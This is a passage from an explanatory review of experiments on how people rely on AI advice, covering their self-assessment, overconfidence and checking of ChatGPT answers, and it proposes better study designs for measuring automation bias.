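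The study also tested a tutorial by random assignment, which gives better evidence about causes. After the first set of questions, participants answered four more, and only the tutorial group saw the correct answers and an explanation of any mistakes. The tutorial made people's estimates of their scores more accurate. People who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and scored significantly worse. Overall, the gains in reliance and performance were not statistically significant.

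He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators learned they were better than they had thought, and then felt superior to the AI. That would fit the view that confidence in one's own ability leads people to reject advice. But the tutorial may also have lowered their opinion of the AI, because it got two of the four tutorial questions wrong and so looked less reliable than it was in the test. Accurate self-assessment did not guarantee that people used advice better.

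The experiment could reveal little about automation bias because each set of six questions included only two pieces of wrong advice. A participant could change a right answer to follow wrong advice at most twice per set, and less often if either of their first answers to those two questions was already wrong.

### Whether people who think they did well with AI check it less

After the first ChatGPT experiment, participants described how they had used the chatbot. From these descriptions, Fernandes and colleagues classed 59% of participants as relying on it heavily, pasting in questions and accepting the answers without assessing them.

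| Participants' account of how they used ChatGPT | People | Average score | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on it heavily, without checking | 145 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 3.8 |
| Treated it as a partner | 31 | 13.1 | 18.2 | 5.1 |
| Used it to check their own answers | 53 | 13.3 | 16.3 | 3.0 |
| Unclear, or did not find it useful | About 16 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 5.5 |

The preprint gives the averages in the last two rows the other way round, apparently by mistake. Fifty-three whole-number scores can't average exactly 10.5, but they can average 13.302 (705 divided by 53), the figure printed for the other group.

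People who relied heavily on ChatGPT, taking its answers without checking, overestimated their results only slightly more than people who used it to check their own answers. The difference was less than one question and could easily be chance. The group that seems to have benefited least from ChatGPT overestimated most. That group is tiny, but the result fits the example above, because ChatGPT did better on the test than most people working alone, so anyone who ignored it would probably have lost marks. People who treated ChatGPT as a partner also overestimated a lot, although Fernandes and colleagues saw no sign that how people used it affected their performance or self-assessment.

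The chat records support the impression that many people did little checking. Participants sent 11,944 prompts, and 3,074 remained after Fernandes and colleagues removed those that mostly copied the question. The remaining prompts, which include greetings, average about 0.6 per question answered. However, participants could have checked answers carefully without typing anything.

To reject a wrong answer, a person must first doubt it, but participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. In the first experiment, it averaged 82.5 out of 100 on right answers and 77.0 on wrong ones. A right answer received more confidence than a wrong one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence was no better than chance at separating the two. People without AI did about as badly, so the difficulty probably lies partly in the questions.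 The ratings apply only to final answers, so they don't show how many of ChatGPT's mistakes people caught and corrected.

People who rate their technical understanding higher are probably very slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The correlations in the two experiments were −0.10 and −0.21, which combine to about −0.16 (95% interval roughly −0.24 to −0.07). One standard deviation more technical understanding would go with a fall in this ability from about 62% to 60%, which is too little to make much difference to how many of a chatbot's mistakes a person notices.

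To test more directly whether people check AI advice, Colombatto and colleagues removed useful steps from the AI's plans. In their second study, they randomly assigned 300 people to plan two events with or without AI advice. Those who saw the AI's plans included 17.9% of the removed steps in their own plans, compared with 24.7% for those who planned alone. Their plans were more complete overall, but because assignment was random, the higher rate of omitting these steps can be attributed to the advice.

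People who began with more confidence in AI included about as many of the missing steps as others did, while people with more confidence in themselves included more. An AI's plan may direct people's attention to what is in it, however much they trust the AI. If so, teaching people to distrust AI might do little to prevent omissions.

Confidence in the AI rose after people saw its plans. Colombatto and colleagues also conclude that seeing advice raised people's confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker. Advice made no difference for people of average initial confidence. People who started out unsure gained slightly more confidence with advice than without it, and those who started out very sure gained slightly less. By the last event, which everyone planned without AI, the groups no longer differed in their confidence in the AI or in themselves.

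*As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a randomised experiment that Koch summarises, suggests a longer effect. People's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence the AI expressed and stayed there after the AI was removed. A chatbot that sounds confident might therefore make people more confident in their own judgments and less willing to take advice the next time.

Koch also describes Lee and colleagues' survey of 319 knowledge workers. Workers who trusted generative AI more reported thinking less critically when they used it, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported doing more to evaluate its output. This matches the distinction between the two beliefs, but the workers were describing their own habits and may have remembered them as better than they were.

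### How to find out whether the errors go together

Fernandes and colleagues do not report whether people with higher AI literacy accepted more of ChatGPT's wrong answers in either experiment. The test scores are only indirect evidence. People one standard deviation higher in technical understanding scored 0.1 to 0.2 of a question lower, so if they accepted more wrong answers, they must have regained most of the lost points elsewhere, perhaps by accepting more right ones.

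Researchers could answer this question better using the chat logs. ChatGPT got about a third of the questions wrong, so it should have given participants roughly 3,100 wrong answers across the two experiments. Researchers could check how often participants submitted these wrong answers, and whether that varied with their technical understanding and with how much they overestimated their scores.

The main obstacle is that participants didn't record an answer before using ChatGPT. Someone who would have chosen the same wrong option alone would look as if they had followed bad advice. The 207 people who worked without AI in the second experiment could help because they answered the same questions. If, for example, 30% of them chose the wrong option that ChatGPT tends to recommend and 80% of ChatGPT users did, the advice would account for about 50 of those 80 percentage points. This comparison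 would correct the average but not any one person's result. It also couldn't show whether technically minded people find those options more tempting even without AI, because the unaided group has no literacy ratings.

A new version of the aircraft experiment could avoid these problems by adding estimates of accuracy and measuring reliance in a separate block of rounds. In the first block, participants would answer before and after each piece of advice, and at the end estimate how many of their first answers, the AI's recommendations and their final answers were right. In the second block, researchers would count how often participants followed wrong advice and rejected right advice. Rejecting a good suggestion could then no longer raise a person's overestimation and lower their measured reliance at the same time.

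People who overrate their first answers would be expected to reject more advice, both correct and wrong, and people who overrate the AI to accept more of both. To test whether confidence causes the difference, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the participants easier practice images. That half would score higher in practice and feel more capable, without being any better at spotting enemy aircraft.
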